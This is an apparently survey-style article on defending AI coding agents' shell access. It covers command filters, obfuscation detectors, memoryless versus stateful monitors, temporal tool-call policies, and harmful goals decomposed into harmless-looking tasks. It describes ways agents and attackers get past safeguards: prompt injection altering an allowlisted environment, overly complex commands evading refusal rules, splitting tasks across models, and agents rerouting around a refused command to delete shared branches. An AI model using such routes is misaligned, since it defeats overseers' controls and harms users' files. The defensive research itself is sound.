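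The filter also needs a safe response when it runs out of time or space. Every parser limits how long or deeply nested a command may be, since otherwise one enormous command could stall the agent. Ptacek and Newsham use two terms from firewalls to describe such failures. A system that fails open stops protecting but lets traffic continue, while one that fails closed blocks everything. The network monitors they studied could only fail open, because traffic flows past a passive monitor even when it isn't working. A command filter stands between the model and the shell, so its designers can choose whether it fails open or closed.

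*Why Your AI Agent's Built-In Safety Needs an Independent Enforcement Layer*, an article from Runtime Guard, a vendor with an interest in the matter, reports that in April 2026 Adversa AI disclosed a flaw in Claude Code. When a command was too complex for its analysis, Claude Code stopped applying its refusal rules and showed an ordinary approval prompt. Anthropic found that users approve more than nine prompts in ten, so showing a prompt is much closer to allowing the command than to blocking it.

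Handley and colleagues warn that an attacker can also exploit a normaliser that fails closed, by overloading it to cut off a site's legitimate connections. The same attack would work on a coding agent, but the victim would lose an afternoon's work, which is usually much better than losing the files.

The most thorough fix is to bypass the shell by having software start a program directly with a list of arguments. Nothing then expands variables, splits fields or removes quotation marks, so the program receives the same arguments that the filter checked. ShellPlan runs its approved commands this way. The agent loses the shell's conveniences, such as feeding one program's output into the next, unless the developer rebuilds them.

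Even then, the program that receives the arguments has to interpret them. The Claude Code flaw of November 2025 lay in a program's own language, so it would have existed even without a shell. The last of the October 2026 advisories shows the same limit. Anthropic's Agent SDK for Python, a kit for building agents, passed the identifier of a saved session to the Claude Code program without checking it. The program could interpret an identifier as one of its own options, and a carefully chosen option could make it run any command. The advisory rates this flaw as critical, although it affected only applications that accepted session identifiers from strangers. Anthropic had already fixed it in July. The separator that Trail of Bits recommends putting before search terms is meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

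### Looking for disguise

These repairs all try to make the filter read a command correctly, but antivirus researchers have also long worked on treating the disguise itself as a warning sign. Most of the work discussed here concerns Windows and PowerShell, Microsoft's shell and scripting language. Malware authors often obfuscate their scripts, rewriting them to look different but do the same thing. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026), which describes a new dataset of malicious scripts, calls this practice pervasive in scripting languages and attributes it mainly to attempts to evade scanners that search for known text.

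Revoke-Obfuscation, which Daniel Bohannon and Lee Holmes released in 2017, is an early and influential detector of this sort. It parses a PowerShell script into a syntax tree and measures features of both the text and the tree, such as how often each kind of element occurs in the tree. A statistical model then combines the measurements into a score. Using the tree helps because an attacker can scramble a script's characters in many ways, but the scrambled script must still contain code to unscramble it, and ordinary scripts contain little code of that kind.

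Other tools use the tree to undo the disguise. They look for a branch whose value depends on nothing outside it, such as one that joins the pieces of a split-up word. They compute the value, put it back into the script as plain text, and repeat until nothing more can be simplified. An ordinary scanner can then search the result. The method can't resolve a value that depends on a file, the date or a reply from the network, because the tool doesn't have that information, and the command filter has the same limitation.

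PowerDecode, another tool, can undo more disguises because it runs the script in a sandbox. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* used PowerDecode first to clean its collection of scripts. Revoke-Obfuscation still detected disguises in some scripts that PowerDecode couldn't undo, so the researchers removed those by hand. Manual cleanup is acceptable for a dataset, but an agent can't wait for a person to decode each command.

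With Microsoft's Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), PowerShell sends a script to the computer's antivirus program just before interpreting it. If the script contains another script in encoded form, PowerShell decodes the inner script and sends that too before running it. The antivirus program therefore doesn't need to predict how PowerShell will decode anything. Of the detection methods here, this one comes closest to eliminating differences between what the detector checks and what the shell runs.

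AMSI works only in interpreters whose developers have built in support for it. It also acts late, when earlier parts of the script may already have run, and the scanner that receives the text must still detect that it is harmful. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* mentions evading AMSI as one purpose of obfuscation, so malware authors evidently think that some disguises work.

Newer detectors use language models or related neural networks. *SENTINEL* (2026) tests one on Windows commands from attackers who "live off the land", meaning they use programs already on the machine and bring no malware. An AI agent with a shell is in a similar position. When set to flag one in a thousand harmless commands, the detector caught 81.8% of the malicious ones, compared with 69.7% for BERT, a widely used language model. *SENTINEL* attributes the gain to a component that reads commands character by character.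 BERT divides text into familiar chunks. A disguised command breaks into fragments, so BERT can't confidently classify it as malicious or harmless.

These figures come from a Windows validation set, and attackers who knew about the detector might evade it more often. *SENTINEL* notes that no labelled collection of similar quality exists for Linux, whose shells coding agents use heavily. Without one, nobody can yet give a comparable error rate for Linux commands, which matter most here.

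### Disguised commands and harmful commands

Users care whether a command is harmful, but a disguise detector only checks whether it is obfuscated. A lot of harmless code is obfuscated, sometimes because a company wants to hide its methods from competitors, and many harmful commands are written plainly. The agent that deleted branches from a shared repository after misreading an instruction had no reason to disguise the command, so a disguise detector would have allowed it.

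*ShellForge* (2026) measured how badly web shell detectors can confuse obfuscation with malice. Web shells are malicious scripts that an attacker leaves on a web server to control it. A detector trained in the usual way had an F1 score of 0.993 on a standard test (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one number, and 1 is perfect). But it flagged 86.24% of harmless obfuscated scripts, because it had largely learned to recognise obfuscation. The standard test hadn't exposed this.

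Adding harmless obfuscated scripts to the training data reduced those false alarms to 2.02%, while the score on the standard test fell slightly, to 0.9805. So this training can correct the confusion, at least for web shells written in PHP. But a buyer who compared products by the standard test score would choose the original detector, which flags nearly every obfuscated script.

In 2001, Handley and colleagues considered whether a network monitor could simply look for attempts at evasion. They were doubtful because the monitor would detect only that something might be wrong, without identifying what, and because real networks carry a good deal of traffic that is very strange but entirely innocent.

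Some defences for AI agents treat disguise as a warning sign. *ClawGuard* (2026) converts each command to a standard form before applying its rules. It also searches the command for features that attackers use to hide things, gives it an obfuscation score based on them, and asks the user to approve any command that scores medium or high. The score can catch tricks that the rules don't cover, but it also counts commands embedded in other commands, which are a normal part of shell scripting. Asking the user is sensible because disguise doesn't prove harm, but it takes up the user's attention, and how much depends on how many ordinary commands reach the threshold.

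Another approach is to predict what a command will do without running it. *ShIOEnv* (2025) ran commands for 86 Linux programs and recorded their output, error messages and changes to the system, producing 1.6 million examples. Small language models trained on these examples then predicted the results of real attackers' commands. Their predictions were closer to the real output than those of a widely used rule-based simulator and of larger models only given instructions, by up to 14.2 percentage points on a measure of textual similarity.

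The purpose was to build honeypots, decoy computers that keep attackers occupied, so the predictions only had to be convincing. A safety check needs more accuracy, because a prediction could closely resemble the real output and still omit the one line that matters, such as one showing that a file was deleted. The records of changes to the system are more promising for command filters because they directly describe the effects the user wants to control.

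### Ten malicious commands in a million

When harmful commands are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it is accurate. If ten of a million commands are malicious, a detector that catches 90% of malicious commands and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will catch nine malicious commands and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms will be real.

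A better detection rate hardly changes this, because even a detector that caught all ten malicious commands would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. With so few malicious commands, *SENTINEL* would catch only about one more than BERT in the million. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0009%, or one harmless command in 110,000. Researchers would need an enormous test set to measure a rate that low.

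Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on who receives them. If an agent runs 500 commands a day, its user gets a false alarm every other day, which is a small burden. A security team that watches 2,000 such agents gets all 1,000 in a day. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 seconds to answer an ordinary approval prompt, and at that speed one person would need about four and a half hours to answer them all.

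The volunteers also approved 55% of the unsafe requests they saw. At that rate, the security team would approve about five of the nine malicious commands that the detector flagged. The detector missed the tenth, so about six of the ten would run. Reviewers might well do worse after dismissing a hundred false alarms in a row.

The share of alarms that are correct rises quickly as malicious commands become more common. If one command in a hundred were malicious, the same detector would raise about 9,000 true alarms and 990 false ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be correct. An agent that has just read a stranger's web page is more likely to propose a malicious command than one that has seen only its user's own files. A detector that examines the text of each command separately can't take that into account.

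## Why some rules cannot be enforced one command at a time

Checking each command without remembering earlier ones sometimes only makes the check less accurate, as with the agent that has just read a stranger's web page. But some rules concern the order or total of an agent's actions, and a check on single commands can't enforce them without also blocking much of what they allow. The standard example is a rule that nothing may leave the machine once the agent has read a secret file. This rule allows the agent to both send messages and read the file, as long as it sends the messages first.

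### What a command leaves behind

A file outlasts the command that wrote it. If an agent edits a program's settings file in the morning, the program will behave differently in the afternoon, even though the same command starts it.

In a long-lived shell, the working directory, variables, aliases and functions (short scripts that the user has named) carry over from one command to the next, according to Linuxtopia's copy of the Bash manual. A command to delete every file in the current folder may be sensible tidying in one working directory but destroy important files in another.

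The shell passes some of its variables, called environment variables, to every program it starts. One of them sets the user's language, which determines whether `ls` prints its error messages in English or French. But a program that the shell starts separately can't change the shell's own settings, according to GNU's Bash manual.

CVE-2026-22708, a flaw in the code editor Cursor, shows how an earlier change can defeat an allowlist. An attacker could use prompt injection to make an unreviewed change to the environment that altered what approved commands did. The user's allowlist may have been sensible, but it approved each command based on what the command normally did, and that could be different after the change. NIST's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, published in January 2026, lists the flaw's severity as 7.2 and version 2.3 of Cursor as the fix. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708*, the US cybersecurity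 agency CISA knew of no exploitation on the day of publication.

### Between the check and the use

Engineers call this kind of gap "time of check to time of use". A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts as if it hadn't. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of such flaws in agents built on language models. It defines them as cases where an agent validates something external, such as a file or a reply from another service, and somebody modifies it before the agent uses it.

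For a command filter, the obvious case is a script that changes after a user reads and approves it but before it runs. A saved allow rule can extend the gap between approval and execution to months. A user who permanently allows a project's test command has judged the tests as they were that day, but the rule will cover whatever the tests contain later.

Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks and adapted three defences from systems security: rewriting the user's prompt, watching for changes in what the agent had checked, and combining two tools into one so that less can happen between them. Together, these cut the share of executed trajectories with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found only one other paper on the subject, a follow-up that showed the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents. In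 those agents, a web page can change between the moment the agent plans a click and the moment it clicks.

If the original check was sound, the fix is to ensure that the script that runs is the one that was checked. For example, the software could store a fingerprint of the script when it is approved and refuse to run the script if the fingerprint no longer matches. This doesn't help with the secret file. Even a filter that examined the agent's message as it was sent would find an ordinary message to an ordinary address, because the message is forbidden due to something the agent did earlier.

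### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when it is about to break a rule. He represents each run of the program as a sequence of steps, which may be infinite. In his broadest definition, a policy is a test on the set of all runs a program could produce, but a monitor can observe only the part of the current run that has already happened.

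The monitor can therefore enforce only policies that define a set of permitted sequences, and the set must meet three conditions. The monitor must be able to judge each run without comparing it with others. It can't allow a violation that later steps would correct, because the program might stop before taking them. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call a policy that meets these conditions a safety property, meaning roughly that nothing bad ever happens.

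A rule that a seller must eventually deliver what a customer has paid for is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove a breach. However long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver later. A monitor can block everything a paid seller tries to do except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing.

There are even safety properties that a monitor can't enforce, because it must be able to prevent the bad event. For example, it can't enforce a rule that nobody waits longer than ten seconds, because it can't stop time from passing.

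Schneider's monitor ends the program at the first attempted violation, whereas a command filter usually refuses only that call and lets the agent continue. According to Schneider, letting a monitor choose either response doesn't change which policies it can enforce.

He describes the monitor itself as a security automaton. It has a set of states *Q*, one of which is current, and a transition function δ that takes the current state and the program's next step and gives a new state. For some combinations δ gives nothing, and then the monitor blocks the step. (Schneider also lets an automaton occupy several states at once, which the examples here don't need.)

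### Why a check without memory fails

A per-call check is a security automaton with one state. Every step it permits leads back to that state, so it permits the same steps throughout a session.

Now take the rule that the agent may send nothing out after it reads the secret file. Suppose the check permits at least one step that reads the file and at least one step that sends something out. The agent can then take the first step followed by the second. The check's verdict on the second step can't depend on what came before, so it permits the forbidden sequence. A memoryless check must therefore refuse every read of the secret file, refuse all sending, or let some forbidden sequence through.

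Refusing all reads or refusing all sends would enforce the rule, but either would also block an agent that sends its message first and reads the file afterwards, which the rule allows. Schneider notes that a stricter policy always enforces a looser one in this way. At the extreme, a monitor that permits nothing enforces every safety property.

The proof applies to any check that sees one command at a time, whether it is a crude pattern list or a highly capable language model. Deciding at random doesn't help either. If the check independently permits *r* with probability *p* and *s* with probability *q*, the forbidden sequence gets through with probability *pq*, which is zero only if *p* or *q* is zero. For example, a check that permits each command half the time would permit the sequence a quarter of the time.

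What the proof does assume is that the verdict depends on the proposed step alone. A filter that consults a log of earlier commands has memory, wherever it keeps the log, and one binary digit of memory is enough:

```
   +-----------+    reads the secret file    +-----------+
   |   CLEAN   | --------------------------> |  EXPOSED  |
   +-----------+                             +-----------+
   stays here on any step                    stays here on any step
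   except reading the file                   except sending
```

The automaton starts in the state CLEAN, where the agent may send anything. Reading the secret file moves the automaton to EXPOSED. EXPOSED has no transition for sending, so the monitor blocks any step that sends something. Schneider draws almost the same diagram for a rule against sending after any file has been read.

The diagram also has no arrow back from EXPOSED. Once an agent has read the file, it can't send anything for the rest of the session, even if its next twenty tasks have nothing to do with the secret. In a short session this hardly matters, but an agent that works all day will probably spend most of the day in EXPOSED.

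### Counting to 500

A filter needs more states to enforce a limit on a total. Suppose an agent may fetch at most 500 customer records in a session and at most 100 per call. A per-call check can enforce the limit of 100, but the agent can still fetch 600 records in six calls. With a per-call limit of 10, it can still exceed 500 in 51 calls. A memoryless check that permits any fetch at all can't hold the total to 500, because it will permit the same fetch every time the agent repeats it.

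A counter solves this. Let the state *k* be the number of records fetched so far, starting at 0. If *k* + *m* is at most 500, the monitor permits a request for *m* records and the automaton moves to state *k* + *m*. Otherwise, the monitor refuses the request. After calls for 100, 100, 100, 80 and 100 records, the state is 480. The monitor would refuse another request for 100, which would bring the total to 580, but would permit a request for 20. The automaton has 501 states, so nine bits are enough to store the current one.

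Schneider's monitor can only stop that request for 100 records. A more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, can also suppress, insert or change a step, so it could reduce the request to 20. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) applies this model to agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. For each combination of state and tool call, its automaton allows, suppresses or modifies the call. The proposed uses include limiting how often an agent calls a tool and inserting a request for the user's consent before a risky operation.

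Edit automata can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties. For example, a monitor could ensure that no payment goes through without a delivery by holding back the payment until the delivery happens, then releasing both. This works only if delaying a step causes no trouble, but an agent often needs the result of one call before it can choose the next.

In August 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, released Dogwood, a language for rules about sequences of tool calls. It extends Cedar, an older language whose rules apply to one request at a time and always give the same answer to the same request. AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for its agent service, gives the example of a rule that lets an agent sell shares only if someone approved the sale of the same number of the same shares within the past hour.

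Counting is easy to get wrong when calls overlap. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that may transfer at most $5,000 and requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and all $6,000 goes out. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and it then refuses the third. The counter for customer records has the same weakness if it adds records only after they arrive.

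AWS's service keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so the caller can restart the count by starting a new session. With a limit of 500 records per session, ten sessions can fetch 5,000. That is fine if the aim is to stop a single session from fetching too many records, but a company that wants to protect its database should tie the count to something the caller can't renew, such as an account. AWS also limits the history a condition can use to the past 24 hours.

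InfoQ reports that rules about past events can take longer to evaluate as the event log grows, and that they can't be checked with Cedar's automated analysis, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. These rules also require a log with authenticated events and accurate times.

### What the monitor has to recognise

An automaton can enforce a rule about reading and sending only if it can detect each read and each send. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obvious and others "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the definition of sending has to include them all. A monitor that identifies these events from the text of shell commands has every gap described in the previous two sections. If it misses a read, the automaton stays in CLEAN, where its rules permit the agent to send.

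The events may also have to be smaller than commands. A single shell command can start several programs, so it can both read a file and send data. If the monitor classes the whole command as a read, the automaton moves from CLEAN to EXPOSED and lets the whole command run, including the send. The monitor has to process the read and the send as separate steps, in the order they occur.

Finally, the agent must not be able to alter the automaton. Storing the automaton's count of records in a file that the agent can edit is no better than asking the agent to keep count.

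### Policies that no single run can violate

Better recognition wouldn't be enough to enforce every policy. Suppose an agent's messages must reveal nothing about a secret that is either yes or no, and the agent sends either report A or report B. In one run the secret is yes and the agent sends A. Whether A reveals the secret depends on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been no, and a record of this run can't contain that. The policy concerns the whole set of possible runs. In 2010, Clarkson and Schneider called such policies hyperproperties.

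Blocking some of the runs can even create a leak. If reports A and B are equally likely whatever the secret is, A reveals nothing. Suppose a monitor then blocks the runs where the secret is yes and the report is B, and those where the secret is no and the report is A. The remaining runs were harmless before, but A now reveals that the secret is yes. Removing runs never violates a safety property, so this policy isn't one, and no monitor of Schneider's kind can enforce it exactly.

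In practice a monitor enforces a stricter rule, such as blocking every message the agent tries to send after it reads the secret file. This keeps the secret out of the agent's messages, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file. Labels that follow the data, which a later section covers, can reduce the number of unrelated messages blocked. A compromised agent could still leak information through the timing or order of permitted calls, as Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge about their own system in *Sapien*.

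### Rules about order in working agents

Researchers have tested several monitors with memory on agents' tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which lets a developer require one call before another. In customer service for a shop, for example, the agent must look up a customer before it opens an order, and that customer must own the order. Whenever the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and uses a logic solver to check whether the extended record is compatible with the rules. If it isn't, the model has to try again. Agent-C's rule language excludes rules that depend on the results of future calls, much as Schneider's analysis would suggest.

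Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and added 17 scenarios for each in which a malicious customer wants something the rules forbid. In the shop scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in five of the 17 (29.4%) without Agent-C and in none with it. On the ordinary shop tasks, the share in which the agent obeyed every rule rose from 93.0% to 100% with Agent-C, and the share it completed rose from 76.5% to 80.5%.

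Agent-C is built to refuse any call that breaks a rule, so its perfect obedience confirms that the software works, but not that the developers wrote the right rules. Part of the gain in completed tasks came from the scoring, which gave no credit for a task that the agent completed by breaking a rule. With Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, the checks also raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds without restrictions to 480.

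Agent-C's rules suit a business that does the same few things every day. A general assistant gets a different job each time, so Tiffany and colleagues have a language model write a new policy for each request. If the user asks the agent to pay a company's invoice, the policy might require the agent to read the list of invoices first, then allow it to make one payment to that company, for an amount on the list. The model writes this initial policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent has read anything that could contain an injected instruction. Their software, Sapien, turns the policy into an automaton.

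Sapien's security test was unusually strict. The attacker was assumed to control the agent completely already, and an attack counted as ruled out only if the policy allowed no sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of mostly short tasks, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. A simple list of permitted tools, also written for each task, ruled out 83% to 87%.

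The difference was larger on Toolathlon, whose tasks take dozens of steps and where the attacks misused tools that the task itself required. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, while the list of tools ruled out 32.4%. This difference isn't due to memory alone, because Sapien's policies also restrict the details of each call and the lists don't. With Sapien, the agent completed nearly as many tasks as without any policy, but the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548. Most of the attacks that remained possible (82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon) depended on meaning, usually the meaning of what the agent wrote in a file or message that the policy allowed.

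Checking tool calls, as Agent-C and Sapien do, is easier than filtering shell commands. A call to a payment tool lists the recipient and the amount in separate fields, so a monitor can easily recognise a payment, whereas a shell command could do almost anything. For the Toolathlon test, Tiffany and colleagues turned off the tool for running Python code and required Sapien's policies to specify which terminal commands to allow. They say their approach works best with narrow tools.

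*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs each shell command in a disposable layer over the file system, records the requests the command makes to the operating system, and holds any network traffic until the policy allows it. The command's changes become permanent only if every action complies. The monitor therefore gets its events from what the command does rather than how it is worded.

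In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, and Tether permits it. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report file, which the policy also allows. When the agent repeats the upload with the same command, Tether refuses it. A filter that checks only the text of each command could not permit the first upload and refuse the second.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from two collections of coding and system-administration work. Tether blocked all 344 harmful sessions within its scope, and wrongly blocked something in 2.3% of the harmless sessions in one collection and 5.0% in the other. They refined the policy by running it on sessions from these collections, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work. They also used the proof assistant Lean to prove seven general properties of the policy, including that secret data never reaches the agent, so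 a policy with memory can still be analyzed formally. The proofs assume that Tether identifies actions correctly, which early versions sometimes failed to do. Adversarial testing exposed gaps in the tracing, and the attackers' success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

Of the 74 harmless sessions that Tether blocked, 17 involved reading secret or sensitive files, often because the agent had searched a large set of folders. A search opens every file it covers, and Tether can't detect whether the agent used the files' contents. In the two-state diagram, the agent has entered the EXPOSED state by accident and can't leave it.

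The perfect detection rate also covers only sessions in which every action ran in the foreground and was a type that Tether models. Tether can block background processes and database access outright, but it can't yet follow data through them. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the sessions in one collection and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content that no monitor of this type can make. For example, an agent that writes malicious code into a file it has permission to edit may not break any rule about the order of its actions.

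## Harmful goals divided into harmless-looking tasks

The monitors in the previous section enforce rules written in advance, such as a ban on sending anything after reading a secret file. Some harmful goals can be reached without breaking any such rule, because each step looks like ordinary work. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) recalls a plot from Isaac Asimov's fiction in which several robots, all forbidden to harm people, each do something that seems innocent and together poison someone. Checking each robot's actions separately would reveal nothing wrong, so preventing the poisoning would require recognising the goal.

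### What counts as decomposition

Researchers call this way of dividing a harmful goal decomposition. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define it for a harmful aim *h* and a series of requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ. The requests are a decomposition of *h* if all of them together are enough to achieve *h* and no single one is. If the symbol ⊨ stands for "is enough to achieve", the two conditions are:

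*q*₁ ∪ *q*₂ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*, and *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*

Suppose one robot stirs a powder into a glass and another serves the glass to a guest. If the powder is poison, the two instructions meet both conditions, because neither alone would have poisoned the guest.

Without the word "harmful", this definition would cover nearly all engineering. A developer who wants a login page asks an agent for a form, a database table and some tests, none of which is a login page by itself. Dividing a job into small tasks is therefore no evidence of bad intent, and a filter that treated it as suspicious would flag most of a developer's ordinary work. The definition depends on the set of harmful aims, which Pramod and colleagues say nobody can know in advance. The same task can also serve either a harmful or a harmless aim. Code that copies a customer database to another server may be part of a backup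 or a theft, depending on who controls the server.

Pramod and colleagues describe the parts as innocuous, but their formula requires only that no part achieves the whole aim, so a part can be mildly harmful in itself. For example, a burglar who breaks a window and then takes the jewels satisfies the formula, although breaking the window is already a crime.

Such cases are common in their benchmark, which contains about 6,200 agent trajectories that a language model completed from existing test cases. In many of the trajectories with a divided goal, the agent does something concretely harmful several requests before the last one. The median gap between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal is ten messages, which gives a defender some time to step in. But it isn't always clear where the harm begins. When raters based on different AI models labelled the same 40 trajectories,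 they chose the same starting message in only 67.5% of them.

### Who divides the goal

In the simplest case, a user splits the goal into separate requests and sends them one after another. If they all go to one agent in one session, the trajectory contains every part, and a defender who reads all of it has the evidence needed to recognize the goal, even though no message states it. A user who spreads the requests over several sessions or accounts leaves only some of them in each.

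The same thing happens when one agent delegates work to others. Pramod and colleagues recommend watching the orchestrator, the agent that hands out the tasks, because its trajectory contains all of them. This works if the defender controls the orchestrator. If the user's own software hands out the tasks, the defender has to connect them in other ways, such as by the account they came from or the computers they involve.

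With prompt injection, the harmful goal often arrives whole, in a single web page or email, and the agent divides it into commands as it would any other job. The trajectory then contains the instruction itself, and the software can record that it came from a tool and not from the user. The defender can also compare what the agent is doing with what the user asked for. An agent that was asked to summarise invoices has no obvious reason to send out the raw rows. However, there is less time to act. In the benchmark's injection cases, the median stretch from the first harmful commitment to completion is two messages, compared with ten for divided requests. (An outside agent that exchanges messages with the user's agent could also send a harmful job in parts, which would remove the advantage of having the whole instruction in one place.)

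Sometimes an agent splits a harmful action into harmless-looking steps without anyone intending harm. When a filter refuses a command, the agent looks for another route to the same result. Users usually want this, and the leading models in Li's ShellPlan trial mostly managed it. It becomes a problem when the new route has the effect that the refusal was meant to prevent. For example, if a rule forbids deleting shared branches, an agent trying to tidy the repository might remove them through several steps that the rules permit.

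The definition above fits this case poorly, because the user's aim was harmless and the parts are the agent's own tool calls, not requests. But the refusal itself is useful evidence for the defender. A monitor that records it can examine the next few actions more strictly, which a per-call check can't do. The monitor would need to store both the text of the refused command and the effect the rule was meant to prevent, since the next attempt will probably look different.

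### Permitted parts, forbidden whole

Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter on a language model's answers can rule out harmful combinations of those answers without severely limiting the model's usefulness. They represent a filter as a set *P* of permitted texts. The filter passes any text in *P* and replaces all other text with something harmless, such as a refusal. A semantic filter defines *P* by meaning, for example by excluding instructions for a crime, and a syntactic filter defines it by form, such as by excluding certain words.

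Suppose a harmful text *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ) consists of parts *e*₁ to *e*ₙ combined according to a structure *S*. A user requests each part in a separate conversation, and the filter checks whether that part is in *P*. Every part is permitted, so the filter passes them all, and the user assembles *w*. A more intelligent filter would make the same decisions, because each part is harmless on its own. The provider could remove the parts from *P*, but harmless programs need many of the same functions as harmful ones.

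This resembles the proof that a check without memory can't enforce a rule about order, but in that proof the forbidden step, sending a message, had to pass the monitor. Here the last step is assembling the pieces, which the user can do on their own computer, where there is no filter.

The argument applies to a filter that checks one conversation at a time, without access to the other parts or the plan that connects them. Glukhov and colleagues did not study "global" filters, which draw on several sources of information. They expect these to be vulnerable too, but they don't prove it. A filter with access to every request from one user could refuse the request that would complete the plan, much as a counter refuses one that would exceed a limit. It would have to recognise the plan from its parts, which is difficult, but the argument doesn't show that it is impossible.

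The user also has to know which parts to request and how to fit them together. For example, a model that is allowed to print the alphabet supplies the parts of every forbidden document, but only a user who already knows a document's text can put the letters in the right order. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their argument can require strong assumptions about the user's knowledge, and that the practical risk has to be assessed case by case.

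They also point out that a tool may assemble the pieces, and a shell can do this with files that earlier commands wrote. But if the harm is the loss of a company's files, it has to happen on the company's computers, where a defender can watch for it. The argument is therefore more worrying for a chatbot whose answers leave the provider's control than for a coding agent on a machine that the defender manages.

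A provider could in principle permit only a fixed set of answers and check every combination of them, but just forty answers give more than a trillion combinations. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that a better classifier won't solve the problem, so providers should treat it as a security issue and rely on access controls and user monitoring.

### The price of a guarantee

A follow-up, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measures how much a set of answers reveals, instead of asking only whether each answer is permitted. Let *p*₀ be the probability that an attacker assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the model, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

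*p*₁ log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

If the attacker's confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is the same ninefold increase, but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer.

Suppose a filter ensures that no answer leaks more than ε on average. If the answers are independent in a certain technical sense, *k* of them together leak at most *k*ε. But a filter without memory has to assume that any question may be one of many, so to keep the total leak over 100 questions to at most 1, it must limit each answer to 0.01.

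One way to cap leakage is to return the real answer only some of the time and an empty one otherwise. If the most revealing answer could leak 0.5, the filter can return real answers to only 2% of the questions it covers. It treats harmless users the same way, so they lose 98% of the value of those answers. The paper also proves an upper limit on how useful any filter with such a cap can be, and this limit is tightest when ordinary users want to know the same things as attackers.

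A filter that kept a running total for each user might largely avoid this drawback, because it could answer normally until the total approached the limit. But it would have to know which requests came from the same person.

The paper compares this with the history of data privacy. Organisations once assumed that removing names from their datasets made the people in them anonymous, but combinations of the remaining details often identified them. Researchers responded with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect what an organisation releases.

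### Dividing a goal between models

Even a provider that remembered everything its users asked could miss parts of a harmful task that went to another company's model. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested splitting tasks between models, using models that are now old. They gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a capable model that refuses malicious requests, and the easy but malicious part to a weaker model that refuses less often. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced working code with a deliberate security flaw 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

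This example clearly shows that the formula doesn't match the word "innocuous". One part was openly malicious, but the stronger model's provider could not have seen it. The stronger model's safety training worked as intended throughout.

Later work found that dividing a harmful task still helps attackers get answers from newer models, especially those that refuse most often. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and models with strong safety training refused. GPT-5, since superseded, answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly. When a weaker model divided the questions and combined GPT-5's replies, the score rose to 50.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose less, from 64.7% to 82.0%.

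The GPT-5 comparison exaggerates the help that an attacker gets, because it counts a refusal as a wrong answer even though anyone could guess some of the multiple-choice answers correctly. Dividing questions seems to help mainly by avoiding refusals, not by making the reasoning clearer, since it made results worse on questions that the stronger model was willing to answer.

Brown and colleagues recommend that providers judge a user's requests together. They found that this improved detection, though harmless requests mixed in with the harmful ones still interfered with it. Their approach addresses Glukhov and colleagues' assumption about memory but relies on a different one, that the provider can trace all the requests to one user.

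### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation in which hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers' software gave Claude the work as separate technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The attackers also claimed to work for genuine security firms and to be testing defences. Because they used the false story and the division into tasks together, the case doesn't show how much either contributed.

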